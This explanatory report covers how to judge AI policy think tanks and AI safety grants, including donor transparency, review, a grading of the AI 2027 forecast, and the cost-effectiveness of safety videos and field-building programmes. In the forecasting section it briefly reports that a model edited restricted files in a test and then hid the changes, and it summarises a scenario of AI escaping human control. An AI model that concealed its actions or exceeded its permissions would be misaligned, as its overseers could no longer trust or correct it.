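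The Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a less military American foreign policy, launched its Think Tank Funding Tracker in January 2025. It scores 50 leading American foreign policy think tanks from 0 to 5 on transparency. Nine were fully transparent, 23 were partly transparent, and 18 disclosed no donors. Quincy also counted at least $110 million from foreign governments and about $35 million from military contractors over five years, and the true sums must be higher because so many donors are undisclosed. Quincy is rating its competitors, several of which it often disagrees with, but readers can compare its scores with what the think tanks publish.

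Both projects concentrate on established think tanks and do not cover most specialist AI groups. The table loosely applies Transparify's scale to some organisations and programmes whose disclosures are easy to find.

| Organisation or programme | What it publishes | Rough score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Nearly all donations of $70,000 or more, with amounts | 4 to 5 |
| CSET | Donors in bands, with no upper limit on the top one | 3 to 4 |
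| Proof News | Names of six donors, no amounts | 2 |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Names of four funders, no amounts | 2 |
| UK Alignment Project | Total and names of backers, no breakdown | 2 |

Several of these organisations would do better on funding disclosure than much of the foreign policy world, though organisations that publish their donors are the easiest to find and include. Even when a group gives no figures, an outsider can often find out what it received by checking funders' grant lists and Manifund's database. This doesn't work for private donors who publish nothing, or for consulting fees paid by companies.

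Even a perfect score is limited evidence of independence, because a think tank that took all its money from OpenAI and published every payment could get five stars. Neither scale covers what donors own, so a reader who sees Jaan Tallinn on a group's list of funders would have to look elsewhere to learn that he invested in Anthropic.

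## How can anyone tell whether the work is good?

AI policy groups publish much of their work on their own websites or as preprints, which are papers posted online before any journal has reviewed them. Journal review can take a year or more, and a report on a bill is of little use after the vote. But readers of unreviewed work can't assume that an independent expert has checked it. They have to look for outside reviews, see who uses the work, or wait to find out whether its predictions come true. Review comes closest to measuring quality, while most of the other measures show how much attention the work gets, and good work is sometimes overlooked.

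### Review by experts

RAND publishes standards for its reports. Authors should state and justify their assumptions, use the best data they can get, make only recommendations that follow from their findings, and keep a temperate tone. Before publication, experts who did not work on a report, some of them from outside RAND, check it against the standards.

Readers rarely see the reviews, so they can't tell whether an objection led to a correction or the authors talked the reviewer out of it. RAND also chooses the reviewers. Choosing its own reviewers is a bigger problem for a small AI think tank, where most people qualified to review a report may be friends of its author and share the report's assumptions.

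The Unjournal, a nonprofit, pays experts a few hundred dollars each to evaluate research that is already online, mostly in economics and other quantitative social science, and publishes their reviews with any reply from the authors. Reviewers rate a paper from 0 to 100 against other recent work in its field and give a range for each rating. One expert might put a paper's methods at 70, with a range of 50 to 85, while another puts them at 40. A journal that accepted the paper would not show readers this disagreement. Few AI policy reports contain the kind of statistical analysis that The Unjournal's reviewers are used to, but a funder could use the same method for other kinds of work.

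But reviewers miss many errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) put nine major errors into each of several papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, who found about three per paper on average. Reviewers also disagree. In 2014 the AI conference NeurIPS gave 166 submissions to two committees, which reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. On average, each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. One favourable review is therefore weak evidence that a report is sound.

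### Signs that somebody used the work

Google Scholar counts academic citations for free, which makes them the easiest measure to collect. They show that other researchers noticed a paper, though some may have cited it as an example of a mistake. Citations also take years to build up, and papers that introduce a new test or dataset tend to get more of them than legal analysis does. A private memo would get no citations even if it changed a minister's mind.

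Overton, a commercial database, searches more than ten million policy documents for references to research. Those documents are closer to the audience policy groups want to reach. But they include think tank reports as well as government papers, so two think tanks that cite each other will both raise their citation counts. The database also misses a lot of influence, because laws seldom have footnotes and an aide who takes an idea from a report may never mention the report in writing.

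Testimony is easy to verify from official records, but an invitation to testify may mean that committee staff respect a witness's knowledge, or just that they like what the witness is going to say. Briefings are harder to check, since often only the organisation knows how many it gave, and a meeting with an intern adds as much to the total as one with a senator. Adopted bill text is more impressive, and software can find the phrases a bill shares with a report. However, only a few percent of bills in the US Congress become law, and several groups may have offered the same wording.

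A dataset that other people build on has filled a gap, but they may have had nothing better to use. METR, the evaluator, measures the length of coding tasks that AI models can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, originally relied on these measurements to predict when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged that the method has "huge weaknesses", including that nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation.

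Counting press mentions measures a report's reach rather than its quality. Journalists favour alarming findings, and an article that mocks a report adds as much to the count as one that praises it.

Some groups also point to the later careers of their staff. Jason Matheny, the first director of CSET, went on to work at the White House and then to run RAND. But he had run a government research agency before CSET existed, so CSET can't claim much credit for his later career. People also disagree about what counts as a good outcome. When Tamay Besiroglu left Epoch AI to co-found a company that aims to automate all work, an investor might have considered the move a success, while a safety funder might have considered it a loss.

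### What policymakers say they want

Most surveys of officials are about academic research, and none of the best-known ones is about AI. Colin and Carole Talbot (2014) surveyed 340 senior British civil servants. 79% said they came across academic work through reports, and 61% through newspapers or weekly magazines. Many valued an academic's general expertise at least as much as any particular study. If the same is true of AI policy, a think tank whose staff are available to answer officials' questions may be more useful than one would judge from its publications.

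Paul Avey and Michael Desch (2014) surveyed current and former senior American national security officials. The 234 who replied, about a quarter of those asked, rated case studies and studies of particular regions as more useful than formal models and advanced statistics. People who like research were probably more willing to reply. Usefulness to officials is also different from accuracy, since a statistical paper can be right but too difficult for most of them to finish.

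Watching what officials do is more informative. In an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues (2021) told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' towns were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters than the other towns. So research can change policy when an official hears about it. But a mayor can send letters cheaply and without anyone's permission, whereas a congressional aide who learns of a loophole in a chip export rule can't close it alone.

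### Rankings by reputation

The best-known ranking of think tanks was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania until his death in 2021. Each year he asked thousands of academics, journalists, donors and think tank staff to nominate and rank institutions in dozens of categories. The Brookings Institution regularly came first.

Nobody can know the work of thousands of think tanks, so voters tended to choose names they recognised. An early edition of the ranking even placed Amnesty International, a campaigning group, among the world's leading think tanks. Critics such as Enrique Mendizabal, who founded the research group On Think Tanks, also doubted that one list could sensibly compare organisations with such different aims. The votes measured fame, which may help predict which organisations officials will talk to. They were of little use for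 judging a new AI policy group with ten employees, because hardly any voters would have read its reports.

### Keeping score of predictions

Events eventually settle whether a forecast was right, so a forecaster can't easily persuade reviewers or voters that their record is better than it is. Forecasts that give a probability are commonly measured by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who admits ignorance by always saying 50% scores 0.25 every time, so anyone with an average above 0.25 would have done better by doing the same.

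Most policy reports don't attach probabilities to their claims, so readers can only count how many turn out right or wrong. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. Neither figure means much unless readers know how hard the predictions were, because a forecaster can score 100% by predicting only things that are almost certain to happen.

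### How AI 2027 has done so far

The most closely watched forecast in AI policy, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is written as a story. Published in April 2025, it describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other a slowdown lets people stay in control. The scenario contains many dates and numbers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues said they were trying to predict accurately, not to recommend a course of action.

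The table compares some of its predictions with what happened. The outcomes come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, an outsider's *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) and Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a check by *MIT Technology Review*.

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, by mid-2025 | The best model reached 74.5%, up from 72% |
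| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that in October |
| OpenBrain is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The leading American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| China merges its AI projects by mid-2026 | It had not done so |
| A model becomes a dangerous hacker in early 2027 | Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws about a year early |
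| 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington | No protest of that size took place |

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, whose staff wrote the scenario, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated the pace of progress for each numerical prediction, and overall it put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event that the scenario puts ten months after publication takes about 15 months to arrive. The group judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule.

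That 65% depended on how the authors averaged the predictions. They grouped the 15 predictions into categories and then combined the categories. A simple average of the individual predictions would have put the pace at 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected, so a simple average gives that one subject nearly half the weight. The authors chose the less flattering method, which counts in their favour.

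The result for METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can handle depended just as much on which forecast it was compared with. The measure was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had published with the scenario, and that graph contained an error.

In August, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They also dropped some old predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025. The prediction for one of those tests, SWE-bench, had been one of the clearest misses. A forecaster may have good reasons to stop tracking an old test, but dropping misses makes the forecaster's record look better. The effect here isn't obvious, because the authors also dropped predictions about computing power, many of which had done well.

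The forecasters were most wrong about how much the public would care about AI. A survey they had chosen as the measure showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have picked a different one. They may be right, since AI does seem far more prominent than it was. But forecasters look harder for faults in a measure when it shows they were wrong, which is a reason to have someone else grade their predictions.

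By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the part of the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Yet less than three months earlier, even their own model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The estimate supports the scenario and counts against the model, but it is uncertain evidence for both conclusions because METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

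Outsiders have reached broadly similar verdicts by other methods. In April 2026 the *AI 2027 Tracker*, whose author has no link to the scenario's authors, rated 14 of 53 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. The tracker's author adds up the first three groups and gets 27 out of 53, or 51%. A supporter could just as accurately report 27 out of 31, or 87%, by leaving out the predictions that are still undecided, and a critic could report 26% by counting only the confirmed ones.

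An earlier check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), concluded at the end of September 2025 that events were only about a month behind the scenario. The scenario was then barely six months old, so a one-month delay means events were moving at roughly 80% of the predicted pace.

Descriptive predictions leave more room for judgement. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed more cautious estimates to the original project, acknowledges in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) that it is hard to measure how accurate a story was. In the story, people who sympathise with AI safety lose influence or their jobs at the leading company in May 2027. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch sees a parallel because officials in both cases treated concern for safety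 as disloyalty. But another grader could count the prediction as wrong, because the fictional company gets on well with the government and the real dispute was with a whole company rather than some of its staff.

One remedy is to set the grading rules before the evidence arrives. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a different forecast of rapid AI progress and states in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

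### What a good score would prove

A pace of 65% to 90% is close to what some of the authors expected, so it is less of a failure than it sounds. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 was their single most likely year for AI to match human abilities, but that their median estimates were after 2027. In a comment on a critic's post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, one of them wrote that the scenario was roughly their 80th percentile for speed, meaning that they saw about a 20% chance of things moving faster. A detailed story is also nearly certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains ten independent events, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 11%.

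The scenario's record looks better when compared with other people's. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, had expected the least progress. AI experts had also expected too little, and company leaders slightly too much. These groups answered different questions from the ones in the scenario, so the comparison is indirect. In a survey that asked about some of the same things, forecasters overestimated the 2025 SWE-bench score, as the scenario had, but underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half.

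The scenario's warning is that an AI built in a hurry could have goals of its own and that people would lose control of it. Accurate predictions about revenue and computing power would not show that this warning is right, because someone who expected equally fast progress and a happy ending could have made the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. Likewise, if superintelligence arrives in 2031, the date will have been wrong but the danger could be just as real. Some observations bear on the warning more directly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview found a way to edit restricted files and then, without being told to, hid the changes.

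A good record of forecasting technology does not carry over to politics. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviews a 2021 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, followed by AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological systems, which mostly didn't happen. The misses in AI 2027 on China, protest and public concern fit the same pattern. This matters for policy groups because their advice usually depends on how governments and voters will react, which even the best technical forecasters have predicted least well.

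### Why recommendations are harder to grade

Policy recommendations are hard to judge by their results because people see what happens with a policy or without it, never both. Suppose a think tank recommends licences for developers of powerful AI, Congress agrees, and ten years pass without a disaster. The licences may have prevented one, or there may have been none to prevent. If Congress refuses and nothing bad happens, the advice may still have been sound, just as it is sensible to insure a house that never burns down. Legislators also tend to amend proposals before adopting them, so if the policy fails, the think tank can blame the amendments.

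People also disagree about what counts as success. Two readers may both expect a licensing rule to delay new models by six months, but one will see the delay as a drawback and the other as the purpose of the rule.

Graders can still check the factual predictions in a recommendation. A proposal for licences could state how many developers the rule would cover, what compliance would cost each of them, and how soon the agency would issue its first licence. If the authors expected 15 developers to need licences and 60 do, they misunderstood the industry, whether or not licensing is a good idea. Comparing places with different rules can sometimes help too. Illinois will soon require audits and California will not, but the same few companies operate in both states, and a company audited for Illinois would probably behave the same way in California.

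### Who deserves the credit for a law?

Evaluators of think tanks have borrowed two methods for deciding whether a piece of work had an effect. In contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, the evaluator writes down each step by which the work was supposed to lead to the result, looks for evidence of each one, and then looks for other explanations of the result. In process tracing, which comes from political science, the evaluator considers how likely each piece of evidence would be if the work had an effect, and how likely it would be if the work had none.

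In an invented example, a think tank publishes a report in March. It proposes requiring AI developers to disclose serious security breaches to a federal office within 72 hours, and requiring the office to publish an anonymised summary every three months. In November Congress passes a law with both requirements, and the think tank tells its funders that it was responsible for the law.

| Evidence | Effect on the report's share of the credit |
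|---|---|
| The law repeats the report's unusual definition of a breach, including a drafting mistake | Raises it a lot, since nobody else is likely to make the same mistake |
| In April an aide to the bill's sponsor emailed the author to ask how to word the clause | Raises it a lot |
| The sponsor praised the report in a speech in October | Raises it slightly; the sponsor may have found it after making up their mind |
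| The law uses the same 72-hour deadline | Hardly changes it, because European data protection law already has one |
| A breach at an AI company made headlines in June | Lowers it, since Congress might have acted anyway |
| Two other groups asked for the same clause and have their own emails to prove it | Lowers it |
| The sponsor had introduced a nearly identical bill two years earlier | Lowers it a lot |

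An evaluator can put rough numbers on this. They might start with a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the person who drafted the clause used the report. If the copied mistake is 30 times as likely when the drafter used the report as when they didn't, the odds become 30 to 4, or a chance of 88%. The 72-hour deadline might be only 1.5 times as likely, which on its own would raise the chance from 20% to 27%. The ratios are guesses, but writing them down lets other people dispute specific numbers.

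Even a copied mistake shows only that the drafter used the report, not that the law would have failed without it. After the June breach, Congress might have passed a reporting rule anyway, with a different definition and no public summaries. The report would then deserve credit for the definition and the summaries, and perhaps for saving the aides a few weeks. The evaluator should ask the aides what they would have done without the report, preferably before telling them which organisation wants to know, because people give a friend more credit when the friend's funding is at stake.

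Several groups can each be right that a law would have failed without them. If it needed both a think tank's wording and another group's lobbying to pass, removing either would have stopped it. A funder that supports both groups and adds up their claims will count the same law twice.

### Will organisations game the measures?

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops working well once people aim at it. Grantmakers have cited this as a reason not to publish targets for grantees, and every measure of finished work has the same weakness. Colleagues can agree to cite each other, and a forecaster can pad a record with safe predictions, sometimes without meaning to. For instance, the AI Futures Project's scenario describes an AI company that writes down the rules its model should follow. When grading the scenario, the organisation acknowledged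 that companies were already doing this when it was published.

People who favour measurement reply that several measures together are harder to game than one. For example, a think tank that exaggerates to get into the newspapers will get lower marks from careful reviewers, and one that predicts the obvious to improve its prediction accuracy won't be invited to testify to committees about those predictions.

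Combining several measures of quality works only when they don't all depend on the same thing. Citations, press coverage, testimony and ranking all tend to rise with fame, so a famous think tank could do well on all four with mediocre analysis. A funder would learn more by combining a record of dated predictions with reviews by people who don't know who wrote the report, so that the author's reputation doesn't affect their judgement.

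Measurement also takes time, and a group of five people that logs every meeting and citation will do less research. Its funder could pick two or three of its reports at random each year, after publication, and pay outside experts to review them, which would take almost none of the group's time. Staff wouldn't know which reports the funder would pick, so they would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

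## What does a dollar of funding buy?

An excellent report can still be a poor use of a grant if the same money would have paid for three others just as good. To compare grants, a funder needs a unit of benefit to divide by the cost. GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, publishes spreadsheets that estimate, for example, the cost of saving a life with mosquito nets, and readers can replace any number they doubt. Hardly anyone has published similar calculations for AI safety. The most detailed ones cover online videos and programmes that bring researchers into the field. Adjusting a single judgement can change their results tenfold, and none of them covers policy papers.

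### Minutes of attention per dollar

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing time each dollar had bought from channels that explain AI risk. Marcus Abramovitch recommends grants on Manifund, which Austin Chen helps to run, and Chen wanted better estimates of what the work Manifund funds achieves. They called the study *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* and began with video because its output and view counts are public, unlike much policy work. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

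score = (views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

The first three terms give the minutes people spent watching. Abramovitch collected views and video lengths with a script and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, unless the channel's owner supplied real data. The cost includes unpaid work at a market salary, because a creator who works for nothing today will probably want to be paid later. Abramovitch then subtracted the channel's income from advertising and sponsors.

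The other three terms are judgements. Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for people with more influence or useful skills. It usually falls between 1 and 10, though an audience of only the US president might rate a billion. Fidelity is how much a minute of the channel is worth compared with a minute from Robert Miles, who has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Alignment runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator wants viewers to hear. A donor who mainly wants people to change careers might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development and −1 to one that calls for speeding it up. Two donors who disagree about AI could therefore give the same video opposite scores.

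Michael Dickens, a reader of the study, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. The table compares his figures with minutes watched per dollar, before any quality weights. Most of the minutes figures are approximate because they are back-calculated from Dickens's combined rankings.

| Channel | Views per dollar | Minutes watched per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | about 360 |
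| AI Species | 35 | about 360 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | about 250 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | about 170 |
| AI Risk Network | 8 | about 140 |
| The Inside View | 7 | about 60 |
| Robert Miles AI Safety | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | about 30 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | about 20 |
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

With the quality weights added, AI Species and Cognitive Revolution were among the leaders, and Rational Animations came eighth. A good channel produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. A donor who paid people the average world income to watch videos would get about 10 minutes per dollar. YouTube or Super Bowl advertising would buy about 8, though the Super Bowl figure rises to 24 after an adjustment for its mostly American audience.

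### Robert Miles, recalculated

If every viewer had watched to the end, people would have spent about 96 million minutes on Miles's channel. A third of that is 31.6 million minutes. Abramovitch put the cost at $100,000 a year for ten years, or $1 million, which gives 31.6 minutes per dollar. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, and the other two weights were 1, so the final score was 379 (31.6 × 12).

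Rational Animations got an audience weight of 4. With that weight and the same viewing time, Miles would score 126 and drop from above the range for a good channel to below it. The score for The Inside View, an interview channel, changes even more. The study's combined weight of 0.2 gives it about 12 adjusted minutes per dollar. The channel's owner, Michaël Trazzi, proposed 2.7, which would give it about 160.

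The weight of 12 came partly from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and all of them named Miles first. Three said they worked in the field because of Miles's videos. Four of the 50 were acquaintances who work in AI safety, and the rest were mostly people Abramovitch met at a San Francisco workspace called Mox and at a weekly social event. Trazzi objected that people thought of Miles first because Miles had for years been almost the only person making such videos. Abramovitch accepted that the poll leaned towards San Francisco but thought the weight should, if anything, be higher.

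The three career changes are better evidence than name recognition. But a poll taken where AI safety people gather will include viewers the videos persuaded and miss the far larger number who watched and did nothing.

The factual inputs were uncertain too. Miles replied that people had watched the channel for 46.4 million minutes, and estimated another 97.3 million for Miles's AI videos on Computerphile, which other people run. Miles had also received only about $300,000 in grants. These figures raise the score from 379 to about 5,700. That is too high, because it leaves out Miles's unpaid years and Computerphile's production costs. With the original $1 million instead of $300,000, the score would be about 1,700.

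Trazzi found that the study had understated the watch time of the TikTok clips roughly tenfold. The correction raised the figure from 18 to 160 minutes per dollar. Trazzi had offered to help with the data if Abramovitch and Chen delayed publication, but they preferred to publish quickly and make corrections in public.

How the study treats income matters as much as any of these corrections. Cognitive Revolution, a podcast, cost about $750,000 over two years and earned $500,000, so the study divides its minutes by $250,000. Dividing by the full cost would cut its score by two-thirds. A channel that broke even would have a net cost of zero and an infinite score. Abramovitch acknowledged that profitable shows "somewhat" break the formula.

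### Watching is not the same as acting

Several readers objected to the unit itself. Percy, a film director who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube's data show exposure and cost but not whether viewers understood or believed what they saw. Lucia, another commenter, wanted the calculation to go beyond watching and include changes in knowledge and then in behaviour.

Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) proposes multiplying views by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. Siliconversations, a small channel, made a video with the campaign group ControlAI urging viewers to email their representatives about AI. About 80,000 views led to more than 2,000 emails, or at least 2.5 per 100 views. Rational Animations also made a video with ControlAI, which got 1.4 million views but, according to people Trazzi spoke to, led to many fewer emails.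 If it produced fewer than 2,000, its rate was below 0.15 per 100 views. Trazzi would also give extra weight to original work and to whatever kind of video is scarcest.

Emails are easy to count, but counting them favours videos that ask for something quick. Abramovitch agrees that the aim is action, such as a career change or a letter to the government. But people often need one to three years of contact with these ideas before they change careers, so Abramovitch uses minutes as a stand-in. Trazzi accepts that a count of immediate actions would miss slow effects. Under such a count, Miles would probably get no credit for the three people in the poll.

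Dickens doubted that every minute counts equally, since a viewer's hundredth minute probably matters far less than the first. Trazzi's clips come first in the table on views and last on minutes, so their ranking depends on which measure is used. Abramovitch answered that few people have ever acted because of a one-minute video. Advertising prices give him some support. Drew Spartz, who makes the long videos on AI Species, said that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip. At that discount, the 217 TikTok views are worth 2 to 22 views of a longer video, fewer than the 35 that a dollar bought on AI Species.

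Trazzi was also surprised that Rational Animations ranked so low, given that it had the most views and some of the best production. Abramovitch replied that the low score reflected the channel's high spending and was not a criticism. It had spent about $4.4 million, which he said was more than all the others combined. Expensive videos can still do well, as AI in Context's $126,000 video did. But a ratio is a poor guide for a donor with millions to give, because a cheap channel with a high score may have no good use for that much money. The study measures what past spending bought on average, and additional funding may buy less per dollar.

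The host of Doom Debates complained that the method is unfair to young channels, which pay for equipment and practice before they have an audience. Abramovitch refused to count expected growth because every creator would predict high growth. Another commenter noted that anyone judging video as a whole should include the channels that failed. This matters because Mox advertised a fellowship for twenty new video makers by claiming that a dollar yields about 120 viewer-minutes. That figure comes from existing channels, and some of the twenty will presumably never find an audience.

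Even a successful team's results vary a lot. 80,000 Hours (2025), the careers charity behind AI in Context, reported that its first two long videos each cost $160,000 to $175,000, including staff time. The first, about the AI 2027 scenario, was watched for 1.4 million hours, at $0.11 an hour, and the second for 419,000 hours, at $0.39 an hour.

80,000 Hours is unsure how much an hour of viewing is worth, with estimates ranging from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. On those estimates, it spent between $0.33 and $33 on the first video for the equivalent of each reading hour, and between about $1.20 and $117 on the second. The charity thinks the spending compares well with its other programmes even on the pessimistic estimate, but it has no good data on whether viewers changed their behaviour.

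Surveys could narrow that range. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such risks, surveyed people before and after they saw articles and videos. On average, 22% changed their minds about whether AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the change persisted. The group applied this rate to its media audience and estimated that 1.8 million people had changed their minds. That estimate is much less reliable than the 22% because it relies mostly on circulation figures, and many subscribers will never have opened the article. A Berkeley student asked for $14,800 on Manifund to compare viewing data with what people understood, using eight watch parties of ten people each. The results would be more useful to funders than a more exact count of minutes watched.

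### Research years per million dollars

Two years before the video study, the Center for AI Safety tried to measure something closer to a result in *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023). The paper's unit is the quality-adjusted research year, which is 2,000 hours of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

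The model adjusts other people's work to this standard. A professor's hour counts as 10 of a scientist's hours, and an engineer's or doctoral student's hour counts as a tenth of a scientist's hour. Work on trojans, which are hidden faults planted in an AI model, counts as 10 times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness. Research done a year later counts 20% less, and the model also allows for people leaving the field. It adds up each participant's expected research over 60 years with and without the programme, and takes the difference.

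In the center's simplest example, a $100,000 programme reaches 100 researchers and gives each a 1% chance of spending a 60-year career on relevant work. The expected gain is 0.6 research years per person and 60 in total, or 600 per million dollars. The results for real events at a large AI conference, and for paying a researcher, are below.

| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Per $1 million |
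|---|---|---|---|
| Social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop with prizes | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| A talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| A talented doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The scientist's single year counts as 84 because the model assumes the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a subject ten times as relevant, which makes 100 before discounts. A $5,200 party still comes out ahead because it cost about $15 per guest, many guests were professors, and the model assumes the evening shifted their research very slightly for years afterwards. The center did not conclude that it should hold only parties, because a conference has room for only a limited number.

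*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* applies the same method to programs for students. The Atlas Fellowship, which taught reasoning skills along with some AI safety, came last with 4.7 research years per million dollars. The party's figure is about 6,000 times higher.

The results depend most on how relevant the research is and how much a programme changes that relevance. The center assumed that the Trojan Detection Challenge would shift 2% of later research by its scientists, professors and doctoral students towards trojans, raising the average relevance of their research from 5.05 to 5.15. Nearly all the lasting benefit comes from that increase of 0.1. For a slightly cheaper competition on a subject with a relevance of 100, the model's estimate would have been 9,900 research years per million dollars instead of 390. The center says that two plausible views on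 relevance could produce results that differ by more than a factor of 1,000.

The organisation was judging its own events, and it took these figures from practitioners' guesses, which its staff then adjusted. It acknowledged that this was "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar people who did not take part. No such comparison seems to have followed. The organisation did publish its code, which let outsiders check the model, and one reader who ran the student version asked where a tenfold factor came from.

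*Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* is closer to a check on outcomes, because it looked at what became of people who attended a training programme. In a comment, its author compared the two methods using a cost of $30,000 per new researcher. If each new researcher does the equivalent of ten years' work, a million dollars buys 333 research years, which the author thought was similar to some of the center's estimates. The ten years are an assumption, however, and at two years each the total would be 67 research years.

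### Why a policy paper is harder

The work of politicians and lobbyists has no value in the center's unit, so a paper that changed a law without producing any research would score zero. A funder could measure the change in the law instead, but would then have to estimate how much more likely the paper made that change.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a think tank spends $200,000 on a report that supports a bill. The funder believes the law would prevent $1 billion of harm, after subtracting compliance costs, and that the bill has a 20% chance of passing without the report.

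| Chance of passing with the report | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% (the report annoys a key senator) | −$1 million | −$5 |
| 20.01% | $100,000 | $0.50 |
| 20.1% | $1 million | $5 |
| 21% | $10 million | $50 |

The grant looks ten times better if it raises a bill's chance of passing from 20% to 21% rather than to 20.1%, but nobody can tell those two outcomes apart. Data would not settle the matter, because reliably detecting a rise from 20% to 21% would take about 25,000 bills with a report and 25,000 similar bills without one. The value of the law is just as uncertain. If it could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion, the three positive results range from 5 cents to $500 per dollar. A reader who thinks the law would do harm would reverse the sign of every result, as with the alignment weight for videos.

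Video makers know how many people watched and for how long. Similar counts are less useful for a policy paper, because one aide who drafts the relevant clause may matter more than 10,000 other readers. An estimate of what a dollar buys would have to weight readers by how much they matter, and a weight that can be anywhere from 1 to a billion hardly narrows the estimate.

The arithmetic is more useful for working out how much a report must raise a bill's chances to justify its cost. For the invented $200,000 report, the answer is 0.02 percentage points, or one in 5,000. A grantmaker who knows the committee can say whether that seems plausible without knowing the true figure. If two think tanks want money for reports on the same bill, the value of the law cancels out. The grantmaker then only has to judge which report is more likely to persuade the committee, and whether the difference is worth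 the extra cost.

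## Were the early grants well spent?

Enough time has passed since the first large AI grants to compare their results with what funders hoped for. The grants paid for a great deal of work, and some of the organisations they helped start are now central to the field. It is much harder to show that the money changed government policy or made AI safer.

### What Open Philanthropy expected from CSET

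The largest early grant for AI policy was the $55 million over five years that launched CSET, the Georgetown think tank, in January 2019. In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) reasoned that as AI improved, people would more often call on governments to act. Officials would need good advice because details that nobody could yet foresee would decide whether those actions helped or did harm. Open Philanthropy also thought that people in national security cared too much about having better technology than other countries. A lead doesn't prevent accidents, and a race to get one could make them more likely.

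Much of the case for funding CSET depended on its first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy asked people in defence, intelligence and policymaking about him and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. Open Philanthropy practises "hits-based" giving, accepting that many grants will fail as long as a few succeed on a large scale, and it called CSET an excellent bet.

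| Hope or worry in January 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| CSET will write reports and brief policymakers | It had produced more than 120 reports by the 2021 renewal |
| CSET will prepare people for key policy jobs | Several of its staff moved to the White House |
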